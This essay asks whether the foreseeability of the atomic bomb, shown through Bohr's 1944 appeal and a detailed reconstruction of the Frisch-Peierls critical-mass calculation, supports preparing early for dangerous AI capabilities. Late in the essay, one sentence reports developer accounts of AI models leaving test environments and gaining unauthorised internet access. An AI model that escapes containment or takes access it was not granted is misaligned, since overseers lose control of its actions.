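# The foreseeability of the atomic bomb and the uncertainty of dangerous AI capabilities

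## The comparison and the objection to it

Between May and August 1944, almost a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to start planning for international control of atomic weapons. The historian Finn Aaserud recounts that Bohr wanted the two governments to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, so that talks on control could follow the war. In an interview quoted in MacTutor's *Niels Bohr and nuclear weapons*, the physicist Freeman Dyson traced the whole idea of international control to Bohr.

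People who want governments to prepare for dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this appeal. Their lead-time argument is that preparations must begin before a dangerous capability exists, because they take longer than the warning will allow. A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable large-scale harm, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons. Critics reply that Bohr knew the bomb would work, while nobody today has comparable knowledge about dangerous AI capabilities.

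In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argues that the bomb was very hard to build but that physicists found it reasonably easy to predict. Several of them worked out with pen and paper how much uranium a bomb would need, and they could roughly predict plutonium's potential for fission before anyone had made any. The US government approved the project mainly on the basis of such calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction. Barak thinks AI forecasters are fairly good at predicting near-term performance on particular benchmarks, but poor at predicting anything further ahead or what a benchmark score will mean in the world. He complains that "cargo cult science", in the form of polls of scientists and dubious calculations, now stands in for analysis.

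According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark made an estimate for AI like the one the physicist Arthur Compton made before the first nuclear test. Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. But Compton knew which physical quantities determined the answer to his question, and there is no agreed list of such quantities for AI.

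The philosopher Don Howard goes further than Barak in *AI vs The Bomb* (2023). He writes that forecasts of nuclear catastrophe rest on "rock-solid science" and that forecasts of human extinction through AI have no scientific basis. But the science he lists includes nuclear winter and decades of war gaming, and Bohr had neither in 1944. Howard compares AI today with nuclear weapons as people understood them long after Hiroshima, which is an easier contrast to draw than one with what Bohr knew.

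### The objection in premises

Neither Barak nor Howard aims his argument at Bohr's appeal (Barak even thinks that Bohr was right to press for openness). Put together and directed at the lead-time argument, the objection runs as follows:

1. By 1944 physicists knew that an atomic bomb would work, because they could calculate it from established physics.
2. Bohr's case for planning international control before any test depended on that knowledge.
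3. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI: no calculation shows when an AI system will gain a given dangerous capability, or whether one ever will.
4. Costly preparation for a danger is reasonable only when somebody has knowledge of that kind.

Conclusion: Bohr's appeal lends no support to preparing for dangerous AI capabilities before they exist, and governments should wait until they know more.

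Premises 1 to 3 are enough to support the part of the conclusion that rejects Bohr as a precedent. To support the other part, the advice to wait, a critic also needs premise 4, because a policy can be sound without any precedent.

Howard comes nearest to defending premise 4. He describes an "apocalyptic fallacy" in which someone assigns an infinite loss to an outcome, so that any probability above zero yields an infinite expected loss and no other harm or benefit can change the total. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to infinite losses. Someone who estimates a large but finite harm still has to ask how probable it is and what preparing would cost. Howard does not oppose regulation, and he welcomed the European Union's AI Act because its drafters started from specific risks they could already identify.

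Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, answer premise 3 in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Building a nuclear bomb requires scientists who understand in detail how it works, so while physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, an onlooker could safely infer that no bomb was near. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that physicists could "grow" bombs without knowing why they worked, as they believe AI developers do with AI. If they are right, ignorance about AI doesn't show that the danger is distant. But it isn't evidence of danger either, so a critic can accept their argument and still ask for evidence that AI is dangerous.

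### What the physicists had to know

Premise 1 depends on a few physical facts that the philosopher Toby Ord explains for non-physicists in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei. It releases energy and more neutrons, which cause further fissions in a chain reaction. If two neutrons from every fission each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at each step. After 80 doublings, one fission becomes about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

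Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Only uranium-235, about 0.7% of the mixture, sustains a fast chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Even pure uranium-235 will not explode in a small lump, because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. The simplest bomb design therefore keeps two pieces apart, each below the critical mass, and fires one at the other down something like a gun barrel.

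The hard part was getting the uranium-235. It is chemically identical to uranium-238, so engineers have to separate the two using their slight difference in weight. According to Ord, this process, called isotope separation or enrichment, took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. Using plutonium avoids enrichment, because a nuclear reactor makes plutonium from uranium-238 and chemists can then separate it, but a plutonium bomb needs a much more difficult design.

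Ord adds that many scientists at first doubted whether the bomb was worth pursuing, since the industrial effort looked impossible in practice. This matters for premise 1 because a physicist could be sure that a large enough lump of uranium-235 would explode but quite unsure whether any country could produce one.

Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. After the news became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer each saw, within about a week of one another, that a chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard had kept the same idea secret since 1933. By late April, Joliot-Curie's team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons, and the German war office had started a secret project. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in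 August 1939, but the American effort made little progress under a poorly funded committee. British work moved ahead, beginning with a 1940 memorandum in which Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued that a bomb was feasible. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the start of the Manhattan Project to October 1941, and General Leslie Groves took charge of it in September 1942. Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, then bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.

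### Five kinds of foresight

The claim "Bohr knew that the bomb would work" concerns only one kind of forecast. A forecaster can ask at least five separate questions about a new technology, and some answers may be more certain than others.

| Kind of foresight | The question for the bomb | The question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Can anyone build one with the resources available? | Can developers build a system with a given dangerous capability? |
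| Date | When will the first bomb be ready? | When will the first such system arrive? |
| Size of effect | How much will one bomb destroy? | How much harm could the capability cause or enable? |
| Spread to rivals | How soon will other states have the bomb? | How soon will other companies and states have the capability? |
| Political consequences | What will states do once they have the bomb, or fear it? | What will states and companies do once they have the capability, or fear it? |

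The history of nuclear weapons shows that people can know a weapon is feasible and still misjudge its effects. By 1954, when the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb known as Castle Bravo, nobody doubted that such a bomb could be built. Yet its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, as Nielsen (2026) recalls at the start of *Which Future?*, an essay on superintelligence. The unexpected fallout killed people.

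Physicists could not have predicted the date of the first bomb from physics alone either, because it depended on when a government would commit to building one. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Even an expert who understood fission perfectly in 1939 could not have predicted that increase from the physics.

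The physicist James Chadwick foresaw early, in broad terms, that the bomb would spread to rivals. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, quotes his recollection of realising in the spring of 1941 that "everybody would think about them before long", meaning the ideas behind the bomb, and that some country would act on them. He was right that the bomb would spread, but Barak notes that the United States drastically misjudged how long the Soviet Union would need. Bohr's forecast was largely political. His memorandum of 3 July 1944, which the Atomic Heritage Foundation reproduces, concerns what would follow if nations failed to agree on control in time, and no measurement on uranium could confirm it.

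The objection looks less straightforward once feasibility and date are treated as separate questions. Premise 1 is about feasibility, while premise 3 combines feasibility and date. A critic who says that physicists knew the bomb would work, whereas nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, is comparing the feasibility of the bomb with the date of dangerous AI. A fair test would compare the two technologies on each question separately.

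### How scholars use the comparison

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. They fall into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only a handful cover the years before Hiroshima in detail. Hatz finds that recent work more often focuses on later arrangements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

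Her main finding is that much of this use does not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Researchers borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, collect warnings about what failed, and point to old proposals to widen the range of ideas that policymakers will consider. For example, Kluth's newspaper column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026) borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two adversaries in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches, and applies it to the AI race. The image can be apt whether or not anyone could have calculated the outcome of either race.

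Hatz uses Bohr's example to widen the range of ideas considered for AI. If a respected physicist could seriously propose international control to Churchill and Roosevelt, she argues, equally ambitious proposals for AI have a precedent. Bohr's certainty hardly matters for that purpose. It matters much more for the lead-time argument, which requires that he was right to act early given what he knew. Her sample may also favor the analogy somewhat, because she left out works that discuss it without engaging with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI. People who think the comparison is worthless seldom write the kind of study she included.

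Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the attempts at international control from 1944 onwards, are more cautious about comparing their own case with AI. They list seven differences between the two technologies. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled early nuclear work. AI research is more open and more international. AI already has great economic value, and newcomers can enter the field more cheaply. Its accident risks are harder to discern and manage. Outsiders can verify nuclear activity more easily than AI activity. Additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, while no similar limit is in sight for AI.

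Zaidi and Dafoe's entry "Discernibility of Risks" bears most directly on the objection. They write that people could readily understand how a nuclear weapon might be dangerous, whereas the accident risks from AI are "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic ...". This point is narrower than premise 3, because it concerns how harm would come about, not whether anyone can predict a capability's arrival. It also covers only accidents, and misuse is easier to picture, for example a terrorist getting an AI's help with a pathogen.

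Zaidi and Dafoe add four differences of historical setting. The negotiations followed a catastrophic war, and they took place between powers that had been allies but had incompatible political and economic systems and knew less about each other than the great powers do now. The fourth difference is what they call a "Visceral Example of Danger": the world had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities. This difference weakens comparisons with the diplomacy of 1946, but not with Bohr's appeal in 1944, when nobody had seen an atomic bomb destroy a city and he had to argue from a danger that his listeners could only imagine. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the whole episode is a single observation, and they advise readers to study how people reasoned and decided at each stage instead of treating the outcome as the main evidence.

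Most popular writing on the analogy passes over 1944 and discusses the period after Hiroshima, when everyone knew the bomb existed. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* (2026) revisits the magazine's own articles from the weeks after the bombing. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, draws its lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control, and from later arms treaties. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn attack the analogy and object to proposals for an AI counterpart to the IAEA. A critic could be right about inspectorates without settling the question of early preparation.

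Two critics writing in September 2026 question the nuclear comparison but still take the threat from advanced AI seriously. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Yet she concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian, concedes more to the objection. It argues that the scale of the threat is still abstract and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Developers have reported that their models left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet, but these incidents are ambiguous and have caused no large-scale damage.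 The essay still argues that the world cannot wait for an equivalent of Hiroshima, so it accepts much of premise 3 while rejecting premise 4.

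## How the bomb's feasibility was calculated

In March 1940, little more than a year after physicists learned of fission, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working at the University of Birmingham, made the calculation that provides much of the support for premise 1. Peierls had published a general formula for critical size in 1939 but had put no numbers into it, because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Around February 1940, Frisch asked him what would happen if someone had a large sample of pure uranium-235, and together they filled in the numbers. They wrote a three-page summary for officials and a seven-page technical appendix. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), these documents were the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in Britain or the United States.

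### From four inputs to 600 grams

The calculation in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) starts with how far a neutron travels through uranium-235 before it splits a nucleus. This distance depends on how densely the nuclei are packed and on the fission cross-section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron. Frisch and Peierls assumed a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre and a cross-section of 10⁻²³ cm² (10 barns). They also assumed that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons on average and that neutrons hardly ever scatter, meaning bounce off a nucleus without splitting it.

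Since 235 grams of uranium-235 contain 6.02 × 10²³ nuclei, the number in each cubic centimetre is

n = 15 × 6.02 × 10²³ / 235 ≈ 3.84 × 10²²

The mean free path is the average distance a neutron covers before it hits a nucleus. It equals one divided by the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre times the cross-section:

λ = 1 / (3.84 × 10²² × 10⁻²³) ≈ 2.6 cm

The critical radius is the radius of a sphere of exactly the critical mass. If each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, one of them has to cause another fission, so about 43% of the neutrons must hit a nucleus and the other 57% can escape. Frisch and Peierls put the critical radius at 0.8 times the mean free path.

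They didn't show where the 0.8 came from, and it was still one of four questions that *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (2022) took up. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) offers a simple answer: the factor follows directly when one puts the memorandum's stated assumptions into Peierls's approximate solution. The rest is the volume of a sphere multiplied by its density:

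r₀ = 0.8 × 2.6 ≈ 2.1 cm

M = (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15 ≈ 580 grams

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at 600 grams, a sphere about the size of a golf ball, and suggested about 1 kg as a suitable size for a bomb.

### Why the neutrons had to be fast

Several physicists had tried to get a chain reaction by mixing uranium with water, which slows the neutrons down and makes them more likely to cause fission. Frisch and Peierls saw that no such mixture could make an effective bomb. In such a mixture, a neutron takes about 10⁻⁴ seconds on average to hit a uranium nucleus, and in that time the heated uranium would burst its container and expand until the neutrons escaped. The explosion would release about as much energy as ordinary explosives. The point was easy to miss. According to Ord, the American programme failed to consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until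 the British explained it.

In pure uranium-235, the neutrons do not need to be slowed. They leave a fission at about 10⁹ cm per second and travel 2.6 cm before hitting another nucleus, which takes 2.6 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Frisch and Peierls assumed that each neutron then causes a fission that yields two new ones, so the number doubles every 2.6 nanoseconds. At that rate, the 80 doublings needed to split about half a kilogram of uranium take about a fifth of a microsecond.

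Frisch and Peierls wrote that no experiment had shown how uranium-235 behaves under fast neutrons, and they relied on "rather simple theoretical arguments" to conclude that almost every collision would cause fission.

They then estimated how much energy the bomb would release before it blew itself apart:

E ≈ 0.2 × M × (r/τ)² × (√(r/r₀) − 1)

Here M is the mass of uranium, r the radius of the sphere and r₀ the critical radius. τ, about 4 nanoseconds, is the time in which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 2.7. The last bracket is the fraction by which the radius grows before the material is too spread out to sustain the reaction. Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, give the example of an 80 kg sphere whose reaction stops once its radius has grown only from 10 cm to 11 cm.

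For a sphere of twice the critical radius, 4.2 cm, with a mass of 4,700 grams, the formula gives

E ≈ 0.2 × 4,700 × (4.2 / 4×10⁻⁹)² × 0.41 ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ ergs

This is about a tenth of the energy available from splitting all the uranium, and equals roughly 10,000 tons of TNT. (Many reprints give 10²² by mistake.) Lestone and Rosen point out that the estimate is within a factor of about two of the yields of both bombs dropped on Japan. But this agreement makes the estimate look better than it was, because a real bare sphere of 4.7 kg is only about a tenth of the critical mass and would not explode. Frisch and Peierls's formula has held up better than their number, and in 1943 Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman, working at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, derived the same expression with a different constant, apparently without knowing of the earlier one.

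### What they told the government

In the summary for officials, Frisch and Peierls claimed a smaller explosion, equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, which would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They estimated that a day after the explosion the radioactive products would still emit 1,000 kilowatts, as much as a hundred tons of radium, and that the wind would carry a cloud that killed everybody in a strip several miles long. They called their estimates of the effects on people rather uncertain, since nobody knew where the material would settle, but they thought that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, and that this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use.

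Frisch and Peierls thought that no shelter would work on a large scale and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the idea, but all the relevant theoretical data were in print. Separating enough uranium-235 would take several months even in the most favourable circumstances, so they argued that Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had a bomb. They used this lead-time argument to urge building a weapon, whereas Bohr wanted to control one.

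Frisch and Peierls proposed separating the isotopes by thermal diffusion. A uranium gas sits between a hot surface and a cold one, the lighter isotope gathers near the hot surface, and the rising current carries it upwards. One pair of concentric tubes, 150 cm long, would produce a difference of about 40% in concentration between its ends, enough to raise the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 1%. They estimated that making 100 grams a day at 90% purity would take about 100,000 tubes. They said they had too little experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, but that it was "certainly not prohibitive".

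Frisch and Peierls told officials that "the only uncertainty" concerned the critical size. They were fairly confident that it was about a pound, but admitted that the estimate relied on unconfirmed theory. They recommended separating a small amount of uranium at once to determine the size.

### A mass 77 times too small

They were right to focus on the critical mass. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives 46 kg as the bare critical mass of a sphere of pure uranium-235, meaning the mass needed without surrounding material to reflect neutrons back. This is about 77 times the memorandum's figure of 600 grams.

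| Input | Value in 1940 | Modern value | What the 1940 value did to the critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission cross-section | 10 barns | 1.24 barns | Made it far too small |
| Neutrons per fission | 2.3 | 2.57 | Made it too large |
| Density | 15 g/cm³ | 18.9 g/cm³ | Made it too large |
| Scattering | Ignored | Most collisions | Made it too large |

An error in the cross-section does so much damage because the calculation cubes it. The critical radius is a fixed multiple of the mean free path, which varies as 1/(cross-section × density). The mass of a sphere varies as the cube of its radius times its density. Putting the two together,

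M ∝ density × 1/(cross-section × density)³ = 1/(cross-section³ × density²)

Frisch and Peierls used a cross-section about eight times too large. Critical mass varies with the inverse cube of the cross-section, so this error lowered their estimate by a factor of roughly 500. Repeating their calculation with 1.24 barns and nothing else changed gives a mean free path of 21 cm and a critical mass of about 300 kg. That is more than six times the true figure, so their other errors must have raised the estimate. Correcting the density reduces the mass to about 190 kg. Scattering and the higher number of neutrons per fission account for the rest of the difference.

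Scattering helps a bomb because a neutron that bounces around inside the sphere has more chances to hit a nucleus and split it before it escapes. The formula that physicists used at Los Alamos from 1943 takes this into account:

r₀ = (π/√3) × √(λ_F × λ_T / (ν − 1)) × 1/(1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σ_F/σ_T)

Here ν is the number of neutrons per fission and σ_F is the fission cross-section. The transport cross-section σ_T covers all collisions except those that leave the neutron travelling forwards, and λ_F and λ_T are the corresponding mean free paths. In real uranium-235, a neutron travels about 17 cm on average before it causes a fission, but only about 4 cm between the collisions included in σ_T. As a result, the critical radius is about 8.4 cm, which is half the fission mean free path instead of 0.8 of it. With modern constants, the formula gives a critical mass of 55 kg, compared with 46 kg from a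 detailed computer simulation.

The memorandum's method was therefore much better than its estimate of the critical mass. In *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, Reed tested Peierls's formula with modern values for fission, scattering and neutrons per fission. Peierls had derived one solution for materials that multiply neutrons weakly and another for those that multiply them strongly, and uranium-235 lies between the two. Reed took the mean of the two solutions and got a critical mass about 14% above the result of the standard diffusion calculation. On Reed's figures, even the worse solution alone would put the mass only about 50% too high. In a later paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed called the analysis "fundamentally sound" despite the low critical mass.

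*Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) is more critical of Peierls. It compares the wartime calculations and concludes that his attempt to improve on an earlier method by the French physicist Francis Perrin produced a worse one. But any weakness in the method is small compared with the error in the cross-section, which was wrong by a factor of eight.

The 10 barns probably came from a misapplied measurement. Mark Chadwick suggests that Frisch and Peierls were influenced by a Paris result of 10 to 11 barns for fast neutrons in natural uranium. That figure covered all collisions, not just fissions, and natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. A note added in March 1994 to one reprint of *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* calls the choice "a surprising slip", but puts the correct value only about three times lower.

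### Why the conclusion survived

Frisch and Peierls's main conclusion was that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make an extremely efficient explosive. This is true whether the amount is 600 grams or 46 kg. An aircraft could carry either, since a typical bomb of the Second World War weighed 500 pounds, or about 227 kg. A conclusion is robust to an error in an input if it holds for every plausible value of that input. This conclusion depended on the amount being kilograms rather than tons, so the estimate could be far off without making it false.

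However, the margin for error was smaller than the masses suggest. A critical mass of one metric ton would be more than 1,700 times the value calculated in the memorandum, but because the calculation cubes the cross-section, a cross-section only 12 times smaller would produce it. The memorandum used a cross-section that was eight times too large.

A physicist in 1940 could also have calculated a critical mass of tons from a published measurement. The American physicist Merle Tuve had measured fission in natural uranium with fast neutrons in 1939, and his result implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. With that value, the memorandum's calculation gives a critical mass of about 9 metric tons. Frisch and Peierls seem not to have known of Tuve's measurement, even though it appeared in a paper by Bohr and John Wheeler that they had read.

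James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, knew of Tuve's result and saw that the 600 grams must be too low. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low, because it was so much smaller than the geometric cross-section of the nucleus, the area of its disc, which is about 1.7 barns. Bohr expected that the fission cross-section for fast neutrons would not exceed that area. So a careful physicist had reason to place the true value between 0.4 and 1.7 barns. If scattering is ignored, the memorandum's calculation gives masses from about 115 kg to 9 tons for this range, which would not have settled whether anyone could build a bomb.

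The Los Alamos formula gives a more encouraging answer. With a transport cross-section of 5 barns, a density of 18.9 g/cm³ and the 1940 figure of 2.3 neutrons per fission, the same range of fission cross-sections gives critical masses from about 40 kg to 760 kg. A bomb at the upper end would have been very expensive but physically possible. The formula accounts for scattering, which Frisch and Peierls had left out. They were right partly because errors in the fission cross-section mattered less in reality than in their simplified calculation. By the summer of 1941 the MAUD committee, which the British government had set up to examine their idea, had better measurements and put the mass at 9 kg, with 43 kg as its pessimistic figure.

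Errors went on cancelling at Los Alamos. In April 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave the bare critical mass as 60 kg. His fission cross-section was too high and his number of neutrons per fission too low, and Mark Chadwick credits the closeness of such early estimates to a lucky coincidence of these errors. (The constants that Oppenheimer listed actually give 77 kg, so he seems to have made an arithmetical slip as well.)

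Perrin's estimate of May 1939 was misleading for a different reason. According to Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, it was the first numerical estimate of the fast-neutron critical mass of a uranium compound. Perrin arrived at about 40 metric tons, or 12 with a tamper, a surrounding layer that reflects neutrons back (often quoted as 44 and 13 US tons). He also seems to have coined the term "critical mass". Reed (2004), in *A reader Inquires*, found "masse critique" in Perrin's paper, whereas Frisch and Peierls wrote only of a critical size, amount or radius.

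Perrin calculated his forty-ton figure for uranium oxide with the natural mixture of isotopes. Anyone who took it as the size of a bomb would have concluded that no aircraft could carry one, because forty tons is about 175 times the weight of a typical wartime bomb. As Frisch and Peierls explained, even a large block of ordinary uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, because too many neutrons slow to energies at which uranium-238 absorbs them. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* describes Perrin's method as correct, but even better inputs would not have made his figure useful for judging a uranium-235 bomb, because it concerned a different material. Frisch did calculate for uranium-235, and his answer was useful even though the cross-section he used was badly wrong.

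Premise 1 therefore needs some qualification for 1940. Established physics provided a sound method and good reason to expect that uranium-235 would explode, but not the critical mass. Two competent physicists got the critical mass wrong by a factor of 77 while describing themselves as fairly confident.

### What the calculation could not show

The error mattered much more for the practical side of the project. A critical mass 77 times as large requires separating at least 77 times as much uranium-235. At 100 grams a day, the 100,000 tubes that Frisch and Peierls imagined would have needed six days to produce 600 grams and about fifteen months to produce 46 kg.

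Ord reports that thermal diffusion, the method Frisch and Peierls proposed, could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade. The Americans used it only late in the war, as the first stage in a chain of different methods. Most of the enrichment effort went into two methods that Frisch and Peierls did not mention: electromagnetic separation, which took about 25% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and gaseous diffusion, which took about 27%. Engineers also could not easily tell which methods would succeed. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges after practical difficulties, but small teams made them work after the war with fairly minor changes, and they proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

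The nuclear constants determine how much uranium-235 a bomb needs, but not which of these methods will work or what the factories will cost. Frisch and Peierls had no calculation to support their claim that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive", though the claim was true for the United States, which paid the cost.

Frisch and Peierls also did not calculate when a bomb could be ready. They thought that separating enough uranium-235 might take several months in the best case. The first uranium bomb exploded over Hiroshima five years and five months after they wrote their memorandum.

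## How far experts and governments believed it, 1933–1943

When Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum, most physicists who had considered an atomic bomb still thought it impossible or impractical. Premise 1 concerns what physicists knew by 1944, but the lead-time argument depends on what people could reasonably have believed earlier, when they had more time to prepare. In the decade before Bohr's appeal, informed opinion moved from denial to near certainty, much faster in some countries than in others.

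### Before the discovery of fission

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". His confidence irritated Leo Szilard, who looked for a way to do it and thought of the neutron chain reaction, by some accounts the next morning. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian pointed out that Szilard's patent was conditional. If one neutron could trigger a nuclear reaction that released more than one neutron, a chain reaction could release a great deal of energy. Nobody knew of any such reaction. Szilard imagined that a neutron would make an atom radioactive, and that the atom would then emit another neutron or two. Parts of his scheme relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons, and no experiment supported any of it.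 He planned to fire neutrons at many materials, beginning with iridium, which is 15 places before uranium in the periodic table. He asked the British authorities to keep the patent secret, hoping that a secret military patent would interest them in the idea. They agreed but did not fund the research.

Wellerstein calls Szilard half crank and half visionary, and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable. Rutherford turned out to be wrong, but the evidence at the time favoured his view. Fermi's team was splitting uranium nuclei from 1934 onwards but thought it was making heavier elements. Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but Ord notes that she offered no proof and that her paper had little influence.

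Before December 1938, forecasters could not calculate whether a bomb was feasible, because they did not know which reaction it would use.

Szilard's early start still had some value. When he heard about fission, he knew at once to check whether each fission released more than one neutron on average. He also asked other physicists not to publish on chain reactions, and persuaded those in the United States, Britain and Denmark, though not Joliot-Curie in Paris. The campaign failed to keep the idea secret, but it led to a system for screening papers that developed into the American government's wartime secrecy rules.

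### Ten per cent and 100,000 to 1

Even after the discovery of fission, physicists disagreed widely about where it would lead. In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and compared it to a doctor's warning about pneumonia. Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first nuclear reactor. Ord tells the story in *The Precipice*. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), an online reply to Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the fuller version from his footnote.

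Fermi's estimate of ten per cent covered only the chain reaction. A bomb also required enough of the right material and a way to set it off, so his probability for a bomb cannot have been higher and was presumably lower.

In Britain that spring, physicists urged the government to secure uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. Officials consulted Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air warfare, and he put the odds against a bomb at 100,000 to 1. His estimate and Fermi's differ by a factor of about 10,000, though they were answering slightly different questions.

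The British government took some precautions even at the low odds Tizard gave. Lord Chatfield, the minister who coordinated defence, consulted the Treasury and the Foreign Office, and the British vice-president of the Belgian company that owned the ore arranged a meeting with its president. Officials decided they did not need to buy the ore immediately, but Tizard's committee was told to continue the research. Such a small probability could justify these steps partly because they cost almost nothing.

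Specialists were not much more confident. Bohr had doubts, and the British scientific attaché in Washington found that American scientists were studying uranium but expected no military use for it. The physicist George Thomson tried to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium, failed, and decided by February 1940 that the work was not worth pursuing. His experiments were a poor guide to whether a bomb could be made from pure uranium-235, which hardly anyone had yet considered. By April 1940, after the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, he was chairing the MAUD committee.

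### What the MAUD Committee concluded

The research that changed minds in Britain cost the government little. Its contracts with four universities came to about £12,000 even after increases, plus £5,000 for a uranium compound, though the universities kept paying several of the professors themselves. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but had grown steadily more convinced, and now thought a bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war.

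The MAUD report of 1941 admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a piece of uranium-235 below the critical mass does not explode. The critical size was still uncertain, but the report considered it most unlikely that its estimate was wrong by enough to change the conclusion. The bomb it described would contain 25 lb (about 11 kg) of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kg, in 64 kg of uranium enriched to 80%, and an aircraft could still carry it.

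The committee expected 25 lb to equal 1,800 tons of TNT "as regards destructive effect". Ord gives the forecast as 3,600 tons, but he is referring to the energy released. In May 1941 Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on explosions, sent the committee a note, on which it based its damage estimate. According to Andrew Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* (2026), Taylor assumed that a uranium bomb would be 50 to 75% less efficient than ordinary explosive at producing a blast wave, because much of its energy would only heat the air. A 50% reduction would bring 3,600 tons down to 1,800, so the two figures are probably compatible.

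The predicted energy release of 3,600 tons of TNT is therefore the right figure to compare with Hiroshima. The bomb dropped there released energy equal to about 13,000 tons, between three and four times the prediction. Using the 1,800-ton figure would make the forecast look seven times too low.

The cost estimate was much worse. The committee expected a plant producing 1 kg of uranium-235 a day, enough for three bombs a month, to cost £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. (Ord says the same plant would produce ten bombs a year, which makes the forecast look less optimistic than it was.) Ord calculates that the American plants for the uranium bomb cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much. By the end of the war they were producing enough material for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months, or about 0.84 kg of uranium-235 a day, slightly less than the committee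 had expected from its plant.

The Americans spent some of the extra money on building plants for several separation methods at once, to save time and in case one method failed. But that explains only part of the gap. Gaseous diffusion, the method the British recommended, cost nearly $500 million by itself. According to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the committee had also dismissed plutonium and electromagnetic separation. The Americans ended up relying on both.

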